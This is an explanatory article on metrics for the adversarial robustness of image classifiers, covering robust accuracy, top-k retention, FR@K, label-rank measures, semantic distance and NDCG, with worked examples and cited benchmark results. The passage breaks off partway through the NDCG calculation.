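# Measuring adversarial robustness beyond top-1 accuracy: rank and confidence metrics

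## Adversarial examples and top-1 robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a model mistake one object for another. Researchers usually report robustness as the percentage of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. That percentage depends only on the class the model ranks first, but a classifier also ranks the other classes and assigns each one a probability. Rank and confidence metrics use this additional information, for instance by measuring how far the correct class falls in the ranking or how much probability it loses.

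### What a classifier outputs

A classifier computes one number, called a logit or score, for every class it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For N classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

This probability is usually called the model's confidence in class i. Softmax keeps the classes in the order of their logits, and the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. For example, a road-sign classifier might receive a photograph of a stop sign and assign probabilities of 0.80 to stop sign, 0.10 to yield, 0.05 to speed limit, 0.03 to no entry and 0.02 to billboard. Stop sign has eight times the probability of yield, so its logit is higher by ln 8, or about 2.08. Doubling all five logits would preserve the order and raise the confidence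 in stop sign from 0.80 to about 0.98, without making the model any better at telling signs apart.

The true class is the image's label in the dataset, here stop sign. The pre-attack label is the class the model ranks first on the unaltered ("clean") image. It differs from the true class when the model misclassifies the clean image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose true class has the highest score. Top-k accuracy is the share whose true class has one of the k highest scores.

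Top-5 accuracy became customary through the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Photographs often show several objects, but each test image had only one label. The organisers therefore let each entry name five classes per image, so that it would not be penalised for naming an object that was present but unlabelled. This also reduces the penalty for confusing similar classes, such as ImageNet's many dog breeds.

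### Perturbations and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. A small perturbation can change a model's classification of an image while the image looks the same to people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to papers from 2014 and 2015 by Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and their co-authors.

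A model's robustness depends on what the attacker may do, which a threat model specifies. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) defines threat models by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, such as yield or billboard for a stop sign. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, say speed limit, and succeeds only if the model outputs that label.

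The attacker's capability is the maximum size of the change it can make to an image, called the perturbation budget. Most work states this budget either in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, or in the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2024) uses the customary ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel colour images in 10 and 100 classes respectively. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each one by at most 8.

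Within a budget ε, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the model's loss on the true class y as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here f(x) is the model's output on the image x. The usual loss L is the cross-entropy, −ln p_y, which grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. Instead of working within a fixed budget, an attacker can search for the smallest δ that changes the label. Both problems are usually too hard to solve exactly, as Dong and colleagues note, so common attacks approximate the solutions.

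Robust accuracy depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Black-box attackers know less. Some can query the model and read its probabilities, some see only the predicted label, and some craft examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer. Dong and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.6%, using a perturbation limit of 8/255. The same iterative attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% with white-box access but only to 70.3% by transfer. An adaptive attack requires more than white-box access, because its designer must also tailor it to the particular defence and to the quantity being measured.

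### The standard attacks

A few attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, often called the basic iterative method (BIM), takes many small steps of the same kind. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly identical to I-FGSM but starts from a random point within the budget. After each step, PGD clips the perturbation back to the permitted size.

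DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps towards the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats this until the predicted label changes. CW minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that stays positive until the model misclassifies the image. Dong and colleagues score such attacks at a fixed budget by discarding any perturbation larger than the budget and keeping the original image.

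AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes; FAB, a minimum-perturbation attack; and Square, a black-box attack that needs no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. The evaluator has no parameters to tune, which removes one way of running a weak test by accident. AutoAttack takes a lot of computing time, and Xie and colleagues remark that a run often takes longer than training the model did.

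### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the true class still ranks first under attack. Let C be the classifier, A(x) the attacked version of image x, and 1[·] a function equal to 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For N test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

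Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. For untargeted attacks Dong and colleagues divide by M, the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) = y_i \;\text{and}\; C(A(x_i)) \neq y_i\big]$$

For targeted attacks, they divide the number of images that end up in the chosen class by all N images. For untargeted attacks, they divide only by the number of images classified correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy and untargeted success rate do not add up to 100%. Suppose a model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. If the images it got wrong at the start stay wrong, the attack succeeds on 19.97% of all images, which is 21.3% of the correctly classified ones. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% would give 26.3%.

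The definition of robust accuracy varies slightly between papers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, count only images that the model labels correctly both before and after the attack. The formula of Dong and colleagues would also count images that the model labels correctly only after the attack, though an attack that raises the loss will rarely correct a label.

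Researchers had good reasons to settle on these numbers. Robust accuracy applies the same worst-case test to every image and every model by checking whether any perturbation within the budget makes the label wrong. An attacker needs only one such perturbation. The result for each image is yes or no, and it doesn't require choosing k or deciding which mistakes are worse than others. Rescaling the logits, as in the doubling above, doesn't change the result, so models with very different confidence levels remain comparable.

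An experimenter, however, can measure only whether a given attack found such a perturbation. A failed attack does not prove that none exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure and can be far too high if the attack is weak. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dong and colleagues, two defences kept 56.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. One was adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. The other was an ensemble of networks trained to encourage differences in their predictions. Under I-FGSM, the adversarially trained network kept 48.3% accuracy and the ensemble 12.2%. Under a black-box attack that reads only the output probabilities, the figures were 48.6% and 2.4%.

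Researchers run several attacks and take the worst result for each image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does this across the clean image, FGSM, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, and CW, and reports AutoAttack separately. AutoAttack has become the common benchmark, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls it the standard tool. It is usually the harder test. On the four adversarially trained ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues used, accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

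### Where the leaderboard stands in 2026

The main public ranking is RobustBench. Its maintainers set it up because, even after more than 3,000 papers on the subject, it was unclear which defences worked and which only appeared to. They run AutoAttack on the models they list, and accept only defences that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and solve no optimisation problem while classifying. They argue that defences that fail these conditions often hinder gradient-based attacks and add little real robustness. If an outside evaluator lowers a model's score further with an adaptive attack, the lower figure becomes its "best known" robust accuracy.

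On 2 April 2026, the top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was a large network from a 2024 paper, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The second-place model, MeanSparse, had a higher robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%. In the same table, an ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, and the adversarially trained network from the 2018 paper that introduced PGD training has 44.04% robust accuracy. On 3 April, the top RobustBench model for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

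The top ImageNet entry on RobustBench is a MeanSparse model with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The robust figure comes from AutoAttack and may be somewhat too high, because adaptive attacks lowered the robust accuracy of the best MeanSparse models by more than two points on both CIFAR datasets. Bunzel also points out that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the 2026 standings mostly reflect work that was already two years old.

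According to Bunzel, papers in this field report clean and robust top-1 accuracy for a new model. Dong and colleagues argued in 2020 that testing at a single perturbation budget is not enough to compare defences, because the order of two defences can reverse when the budget or the number of attack steps changes. They proposed plotting accuracy against both, but the accuracy they plot is still top-1.

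### Three attacked outputs

Suppose that three different attacks on the stop-sign photograph, all within the same budget, lead to the outputs A, B and C.

| Class | Clean | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (true class) | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Yield | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Speed limit | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| No entry | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Billboard | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

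Top-1 accuracy counts A and B as equal failures and C as a full success. It ignores the true class's rank when that class is not first. Stop sign is second in A, only 0.03 behind yield, and last in B, so top-2 accuracy would count A as correct and B as wrong. Top-1 accuracy also ignores which wrong class ranks first, even though a yield sign is also about giving way and a billboard gives drivers no instruction.

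Top-1 accuracy also ignores the probabilities, so it scores C the same as the clean image. But the model's confidence in "stop sign" has fallen from 0.80 to 0.36, and the lead over "yield" is down to 0.02. Wei and colleagues would call the perturbation behind C a "pseudo-attack", meaning one that raises the loss but leaves the top label in place. The cross-entropy loss is 0.22 for the clean image, 0.87 for A and 1.02 for C, so C is worse than A by this measure, even though top-1 accuracy counts A as a failure and C as correct.

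## Whether the true class stays in the top k

Retention at k is the share of attacked images whose true class still has one of the k highest scores. In other words, it is top-k accuracy on attacked images. If $r_i$ is the rank of the true class on attacked image i, where 1 is first place, then for N images

$$\text{retention at } k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r_i \le k\big]$$

At k = 1 this is robust accuracy. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, proposed the complementary measure, the fooling rate at rank K, or FR@K. The ordinary fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. FR@K is the share whose pre-attack label drops out of the top K:

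$$\text{FR@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i) \notin \text{top-}K(A(x_i))\big]$$

Here $C(x_i)$ is the model's label for the clean image, and top-K$(A(x_i))$ is the set of K highest-scored classes for the attacked image. If the model classifies every clean image correctly, $C(x_i)$ is always the true class, so FR@K equals 1 minus retention at K.

The three attacked outputs for the stop-sign photograph give the following values:

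| Output | Rank of stop sign | In top 1 | In top 2 | In top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| B | 5 | no | no | yes |
| C | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Retention at k** | | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| **FR@K** | | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Retention never falls as k grows, and it reaches 100% once k equals the number of classes. The 100% at k = 5 is therefore trivial, since there are only five classes. In B, the model assigns 90% probability to billboard and its lowest probability to stop sign, but stop sign is still in the top five.

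The percentages in the table are averages over three attacks on one photograph. Evaluators of robust accuracy usually keep the worst result for each image instead. Under that rule, only attack B would count, and the photograph would be a failure at every k below 5.

### The chance level

A model that put C classes in random order would have the true class in its top k with probability k/C. This chance level depends heavily on the dataset:

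| Number of classes | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 (road signs above) | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | – |

Suppose a model has 60% retention at 5. On ImageNet this is 120 times the chance level, so the model has clearly kept a lot of information about the image. On CIFAR-10, a random ordering would already reach 50%. The rescaled score (retention − k/C)/(1 − k/C), where C is the number of classes, is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect retention. It is 0.60 for ImageNet and 0.20 for CIFAR-10. For a classifier with two classes, such as malicious and harmless files, the top two always contain the right answer, so only k = 1 is informative.

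Retention can fall below chance, because an attack can do more than scramble the order. An attack that always ranked the true class last would reduce retention at 5 on CIFAR-10 to 0%, compared with 50% for a random order. A value well below 50% on that dataset therefore suggests that the attack pushes the true class down the list rather than only erasing the information in the image.

On ImageNet, the large number of classes is also slightly misleading, because many of them resemble each other. Mopuri and colleagues count 117 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes. If a model under attack still recognised a dog but could no longer tell the breeds apart, and so ranked all 117 breeds first, in random order, it would keep the true breed in the top 5 only 4.3% of the time, but 85% of the time in the top 100. For a photograph of a dog, retention at 100 therefore mostly measures whether the model still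 recognises a dog.

### Reference label, denominator and success rule

Two papers can report different top-k success rates for the same model and attack because they differ on which label they track, which images they count and exactly where they place the cut-off.

FR@K tracks the label the model predicted before the attack, whether or not it was right, so the evaluator does not need correct labels. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) gives this reason for using a similar measure, the share of predictions that differ between clean and attacked inputs, when the evaluator has only black-box access. But FR@K measures stability, not correctness. If a model mistakes a clean stop sign for a yield sign and still does so under attack, its pre-attack label stays in first place even though the model is wrong both times.

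The measured rank after an attack can depend on whether one tracks the true class or the label the network predicted before the attack. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet-type images by raising the cross-entropy loss. The true class ended at an average rank of 752.9 and the pre-attack label at 712.35. They attributed the difference to the images that the network had misclassified before the attack.

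Papers differ on whether attack success rates include images the model misclassified before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) computes untargeted attack success over all inputs, so an image the model already got wrong can count as a success for the attacker. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only the inputs the model first classified correctly, to separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors.

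Top-k retention can also be computed over only the images whose true class was in the top k before the attack. For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 clean images, the true class ranks first on 800, between second and fifth on 150, and lower on 50. After the attack, it is in the top 5 on 600 of the 800, 50 of the 150 and none of the 50. Retention at 5 is then 65% over all images, 75% over those first classified correctly, and 68% over those whose true class started in the top 5. All three are reasonable, but they measure different things, and the 75% leaves out the images on which the model was already unsure.

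Targeted attacks need the opposite filter, because they succeed when a chosen wrong class enters the top k. A larger k makes a targeted attack easier and an untargeted one harder. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) counts a targeted top-5 success only if the target class was outside the top 5 on the clean image and inside it after the attack. In one of its settings, the target was already in the top 5 on 11 of the 600 clean images, and the attack succeeded on 99.49% of the remaining 589.

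The cut-off causes some confusion. In Mopuri and colleagues' formula, an attack succeeds at K only if the label's rank is greater than K. Their text adds that at least K − 1 other labels then score higher, but the number must be at least K. Zhang and colleagues, who call the measure ASR@k (attack success rate at k), say an attack succeeds if the rank is "larger than or equal to k". Read literally, this makes every attack succeed at k = 1, since no rank is below 1. Yet they report success rates at k = 1 as low as 34.6%, and in their example a rank of 20 is a success at k = 10 and a failure at k = 30. They almost certainly meant the strict rule, that the rank must be greater than k. The literal rule at k gives the same value as the strict rule at k − 1. The difference hardly matters at k = 100 but matters a lot at k = 2, where the literal rule would count output A as a successful attack instead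 of a failed one.

*GSBA^K* (2025), which presents a black-box attack that reads the model's scores, sets a stricter condition for untargeted success. The attack must replace all of the original top K labels with labels from outside that set. Output B meets this condition at K = 2, because billboard and no entry have replaced stop sign and yield. It fails at K = 3 because speed limit stays in third place, even though stop sign has fallen to last. With five classes, no attack could meet the condition at K = 3, since only two classes lie outside the original top three. The condition can be met only if K is at most half the number of classes, and a low success rate near that limit is little evidence of where the true class ranks.

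### Other meanings of "retention rate"

Several papers use "retention rate" for a ratio of two top-1 accuracies, which does not depend on k. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) proposed dividing accuracy on images with non-adversarial corruptions, such as noise and blur, by accuracy on clean images. Gupta and Passerone (2025) list the same ratio among their robustness metrics in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, and Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) use it for adversarial attacks in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*.

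The ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy equals retention at 1 among the images first classified correctly, provided that the attack doesn't accidentally correct any errors. For the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, retention at 1 would be 73.71/93.68, or 78.7%. This is only a lower bound on its retention at 2 and at 5 for the same images under the same attack.

The ratio can also favour a model because its clean accuracy is lower. Hsain and colleagues used a neural network to create adversarial CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on simpler classifiers that work from the directions of edges in the image. Under FGSM, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine had almost identical accuracies, 59.7% and 59.8%, but their retention rates were 83% and 69% because their clean accuracies were 71.6% and 86.2%. These clean accuracies were measured on the classifiers'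 training images, which makes the ratios hard to carry over to new images. With another setting of the edge features, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 54.3% on its training images but only 26.9% on held-out images in cross-validation.

Gupta and Passerone also define a "fooling rate" that differs from the one FR@K is based on. They divide the number of correct predictions on clean images by the number on perturbed images, which gives the reciprocal of the retention rate. For the nearest-neighbour classifier it would be 1.20, so it can't be a share of images, which never exceeds 1.

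*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) defines retention as the fraction of an attack's success rate that remains after the experimenter caps how concentrated the perturbation may be, so high retention favors the attacker. The main analysis requires 95% retention.

### FR@K on four networks and seven attacks

Mopuri and colleagues tested FR@K on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, all classified correctly before the attack, so each image's pre-attack label was its true class. They used four image classifiers, from CaffeNet to the newer and much deeper ResNet-152, and computed FR@K for K = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

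The seven attacks included FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW. A fifth, I-FGSM-LL, takes repeated small steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The other two, UAP and GD-UAP, each compute a single perturbation and add it to every image. The perturbation budget was an ℓ∞ norm of 10, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, except for DeepFool and CW, which look for the smallest perturbation and had no fixed limit.

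Mopuri and colleagues compared attacks using a single number, the area under the curve of FR@K against K. A large area means the attack pushes the correct label far down the list.

| Network | FGSM | I-FGSM-LL | PGD | DeepFool | CW | UAP | GD-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
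| VGG-19 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

If the area is the plain average of FR@K over every K from 1 to 100, it equals the average number of places lost, counting at most 100 per label, divided by 100. This is because a label that falls from first place to rank r counts as a success for the attack at every K from 1 to r − 1, which is one success for each place lost. In the stop-sign example, with K from 1 to 4, outputs A, B and C lose one, four and zero places, so the area is (1 + 4 + 0)/(3 × 4) = 5/12, or about 0.42.

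Mopuri and colleagues computed only seven points of the curve and don't explain how they scaled the K axis. DeepFool's very small area suggests that K runs evenly from 1 to 100. If the seven points were equally spaced instead, an attack that almost always changes the top label would have an area of about 0.08 or more, even if it never moved the correct label below second place. On an even axis, half the range lies above K = 50, so the area is a poor measure of whether the correct label stays in the top 5.

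DeepFool scores 0.02 on all four networks because it stops as soon as the label changes, and by then it has usually only swapped the first and second classes. The lowest rank it gave the correct class across all 10,000 images was third. Retention at 5 was therefore 100% on every network, even though DeepFool changed the top label very often.

The same ResNet-152 did far worse under PGD. Since FR@K cannot rise as K grows, an area of 0.71 on an evenly spaced axis implies that PGD removed the correct label from the top 5 on roughly 70% of images or more, so retention at 5 was at most about 30%. An evaluator who used only DeepFool would have concluded that the correct label always stays near the top. Like robust accuracy, measured retention is an upper bound on the worst-case figure. Ruling out stronger attacks requires a mathematical certificate. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification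 for Deep Learning Models* (2025) develops such certificates for top-k predictions when the attacker alters a patch of the image.

CW's score of 0.02 is weaker evidence about the attack itself, because it depends on the learning rate, which sets the attack's step size at each iteration. Mopuri and colleagues found that a higher rate increased FR@K and their two scores for how different the new label is in meaning and appearance. Rates above 0.1 also distorted the images heavily, so the researchers used a rate that kept the average perturbation similar in size to those of the other attacks.

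The area generally declines from CaffeNet to ResNet-152, and Mopuri and colleagues infer from this that newer architectures are more robust. They credit training techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation. The FGSM results fit the inference well, with areas of 0.70 for CaffeNet and 0.19 for ResNet-152. Under PGD the areas are 0.79 and 0.71, so the gap shrinks from 0.51 to 0.08. GoogLeNet, at 0.83, does worse under PGD than the older CaffeNet, and VGG-19 does slightly better than ResNet-152. Under UAP, CaffeNet and ResNet-152 are nearly equal.

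Most of ResNet-152's apparent advantage was therefore resistance to a single-step attack. The ensemble defence that Dong and colleagues tested had the same weakness in top-1 accuracy. Even the PGD figures may understate how far the correct label can fall, because PGD is designed only to raise the loss. An attack aimed at the label's rank could push it lower.

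## How far the true class falls and how wrong the new label is

When an attack changes a classifier's prediction, retention at k and FR@K record only whether the original top class fell past a chosen cut-off. Other measures give that class's exact new rank, or a score based on that rank. Still others measure how reasonable the new top class is as a label for the original image.

### Where the old label went

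*FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) defines the old label's new rank (OLNR) as the rank, after the attack, of the class that the model ranked first before the attack. The paper averages OLNR over misclassified images only. Stop sign falls to second place in output A and fifth in output B, so the mean OLNR is 3.5. Output C is excluded because stop sign is still first.

Interest class rank, from Zhang and colleagues, is the rank of the class of interest after the attack. The class of interest is the true class in an untargeted attack and the chosen wrong class in a targeted attack. The average covers all images, including those on which the attack failed. For A, B and C, the average is (2 + 5 + 1)/3, or 2.67.

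Leaving out failed attacks can make a better defence look worse. Suppose an attack fools a model on all of 100 images, and moves the old label to second place on 80 of them and to 100th place on 20. The mean OLNR is 21.6. A defence then restores the correct label on the 80 mildly affected images and does nothing for the other 20. The mean OLNR rises to 100 because it now covers only those 20 images. The average over all 100 images falls slightly, from 21.6 to 20.8. OLNR is therefore hard to interpret without the fooling rate.

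Both averages are also sensitive to a few extreme cases. Suppose that, on a 1,000-class dataset, one attack moves the true class to second place on 95 images and to last place on 5. Another attack moves it to 50th place on all 100. The mean ranks are 51.9 and 50, so the first attack looks slightly stronger, although it lowered the true class by only one place on 95% of the images. The medians, 2 and 50, represent the typical image much better. Zhang and colleagues describe interest class rank as equivalent to the attack success rate at every k. This holds for the rank on a single image or for the full list of ranks, but the success rates can't be recovered from the mean.

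Reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank, is less sensitive to these extremes. It comes from information retrieval, where it scores a search engine by how high it places the first correct answer. Outputs A, B and C score 0.5, 0.2 and 1. The two attacks above have mean reciprocal ranks of 0.475 and 0.02, which puts them in the same order as the medians. But reciprocal rank hardly distinguishes between low positions. A fall from first to second place lowers it by 0.5, while a fall from 100th to 1,000th lowers it by 0.009.

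Ganeshan and colleagues also use a normalised rank transformation distance, which they value for its robustness to outliers. It measures how far the feature values just before the classification layer shift in rank among themselves. It doesn't use the ranks of the classes, so it doesn't solve the problem with mean OLNR.

### Where the new label came from

Ganeshan and colleagues define the new label's old rank (NLOR) as the position, on the clean image, of the class that ranks first after the attack. The new label in output A is yield, which ranked second on the clean photograph, and the new label in output B is billboard, which ranked fifth. *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) gives two examples with photographs of green snakes. In one, the top class after the attack was "green mamba", which had ranked second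 on the clean image, so NLOR is 2. In the other it was "baseball", which had ranked 117th.

OLNR equals NLOR for both A and B, but the two can differ widely. If an attack raised billboard to 0.46 and left stop sign second at 0.45, OLNR would be 2 and NLOR would be 5. If it instead put yield first and stop sign last, OLNR would be 5 and NLOR would be 2.

Ganeshan and colleagues found such differences on ImageNet-type images. They ran PGD for five steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 4, presumably on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and gave it three different objectives. PGD-ML raises the loss on the class the model currently considers most likely. PGD-CW reduces that class's lead over its strongest rival, and PGD-LL pushes the image towards the least likely class. The fourth attack was their own Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which disturbs the network's internal features at every layer. The results for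 the VGG-16 network were:

| Attack | Fooling rate | Mean OLNR | Mean NLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ML | 99.9% | 308 | 57 |
| PGD-CW | 99.9% | 29 | 6 |
| PGD-LL | 93.8% | 218 | 540 |
| FDA | 97.8% | 455 | 433 |

PGD-ML and PGD-CW have identical fooling rates, but the old label falls about ten times as far under PGD-ML as under PGD-CW. PGD-ML also pushes the old label further down (OLNR) than PGD-LL does, but PGD-LL brings up a much less plausible new label (NLOR), so which of the two is more damaging depends on the measure. The gap is larger on Inception-V3, where PGD-ML has an OLNR of 525 and an NLOR of 62, compared with 92 and 599 for PGD-LL.

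A random ordering of 1,000 classes would give each class an average rank of 500.5. FDA's OLNR of 455 on VGG-16 is close to what we would expect if the new ranking held no information about the old label. If PGD-LL always moved the least likely class to first place, its NLOR would be 1,000. Its actual NLOR is 540, so many images ended up in some other class. These figures are all means, so a minority of extreme images could account for much of the difference between attacks.

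New labels often come from much closer to the top. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, and used PGD and CW to produce 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another. On 71.1% of these, the new label was among the top five classes for the clean image, and on 59.6% it was among the top three. The median NLOR is therefore 2 or 3. A label chosen at random from the 999 wrong classes would be in the top five only 0.4% of the time. The PGD budget was 38/255, far above the customary 4/255, so a small budget does not explain why the new labels ranked so high.

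Ozbulak and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by category. Of the adversarial examples made from pictures of canines, 84.6% were misclassified as another canine class, although canines make up only 130 of the 1,000 classes. For birds, with 59 classes, the figure was 71.4%. They ask whether a switch to a similar class should count as a successful attack or as a plausible misclassification, and think the answer depends on the application. Confusing two brown dog breeds is less serious than misreading a road sign and causing an accident.

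### Distance in meaning and appearance

NLOR uses the model's ranking of classes on the clean image to determine which mistakes are reasonable. Mopuri and colleagues propose two measures that compare the old and new labels directly. Each measure gives an image a score of 1 if the similarity between the two labels is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, then averages these scores over the test images.

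The first, QI-Wup, uses Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on how close two words are in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. If c is the most specific category that contains both labels a and b, then

$$\text{Wup}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{depth}(c)}{\text{depth}(a)+\text{depth}(b)}$$

QI-Vis measures visual similarity as the network has learned it. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, which works as a template for that class. The similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their templates:

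$$\text{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{W_i^\top W_j}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}$$

Mopuri and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.7 for QI-Wup and 0.1 for QI-Vis, because visual similarities are generally much lower. About 95% of pairs of ImageNet classes fall below each threshold, so an attack that picked the new label at random would score about 95% on either measure. A score near 95% therefore means that the new label has almost nothing to do with the old one. Mopuri and colleagues suggest choosing the QI-Wup threshold to suit the application.

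Both measures were computed for the same four networks and seven attacks as FR@K. DeepFool and CW generally caused the least semantic damage, which fits their tendency to swap the top two classes. UAP and GD-UAP, which add one fixed perturbation to every image, caused the most. These two attacks tend to move very different images into the same few classes. On GoogLeNet, UAP's labels for all 50,000 validation images came from only 17% of the classes. Among the attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, I-FGSM-LL did the most semantic damage, as expected from an attack that targets the least likely class.

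The ranking of networks depends on the measure. ResNet-152 had the lowest semantic damage of the four but the highest visual damage, and GoogLeNet had the lowest visual damage. Part of this may be because QI-Vis computes similarity from each network's own weights but applies the same threshold to all of them. Mopuri and colleagues show the supporting percentile graph only for GoogLeNet. They report that the networks largely agree, with an average variance of about 0.0006 per class pair. This is a standard deviation of roughly 0.02, which is small overall but could matter for pairs near the threshold of 0.1.

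Two labels can look alike but differ in meaning, so semantic and visual metrics can rate the same error differently. In one DeepFool example on GoogLeNet, the label changed from brain coral to jackfruit, which has a similar bumpy surface. The change is serious under QI-Wup because the labels' Wu-Palmer similarity is only 0.46, but not under QI-Vis, because their visual similarity is above the threshold. NLOR has its lowest possible value of 2 because jackfruit ranked second on the clean image. Shared context can also make labels visually similar. "Yurt" and "alp" are fairly similar to the network, probably because photographs of both show sky and open landscape.

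Neither kind of similarity measures how harmful a mistake is. Stop signs and speed limit signs are close in meaning, but a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign drives through the junction. An evaluator who cares about consequences would need a separate table that scores the harm of confusing each pair of classes.

### Scoring the attacked list against the clean list

Brama and colleagues adapt normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard score for search results. NDCG adds up the relevance of the results, giving less weight to those further down the page, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. Brama and colleagues use the ranking of classes on the clean image as the best possible order, and take the relevance of each class from its score on that image.

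Their example is a photograph of a toy poodle, which the VGG19 network labels correctly with a probability of 0.62. Miniature poodle has 0.37, standard poodle 0.001, cocker spaniel 0.0004 and seat belt 0.00004. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Rescale the clean logits so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. Toy poodle's logit of 20.328 becomes 1, and miniature poodle's 19.829 becomes 0.98.
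2. Keep only the classes with a clean probability of at least 0.01, here the two poodles. Divide their rescaled logits by the sum, which gives relevances of 0.505 and 0.495. Every other class has relevance 0.
3. Sort the classes by their scores on the attacked image, and let each class carry its clean relevance to its new position. Classes whose probability on the attacked image is below 0.001 get a relevance of 0.
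4. Add up the discounted relevances down to place n, and divide by the same sum for the clean image.

With $R_i$ as the relevance of the class in place i, the sum in step 4 is

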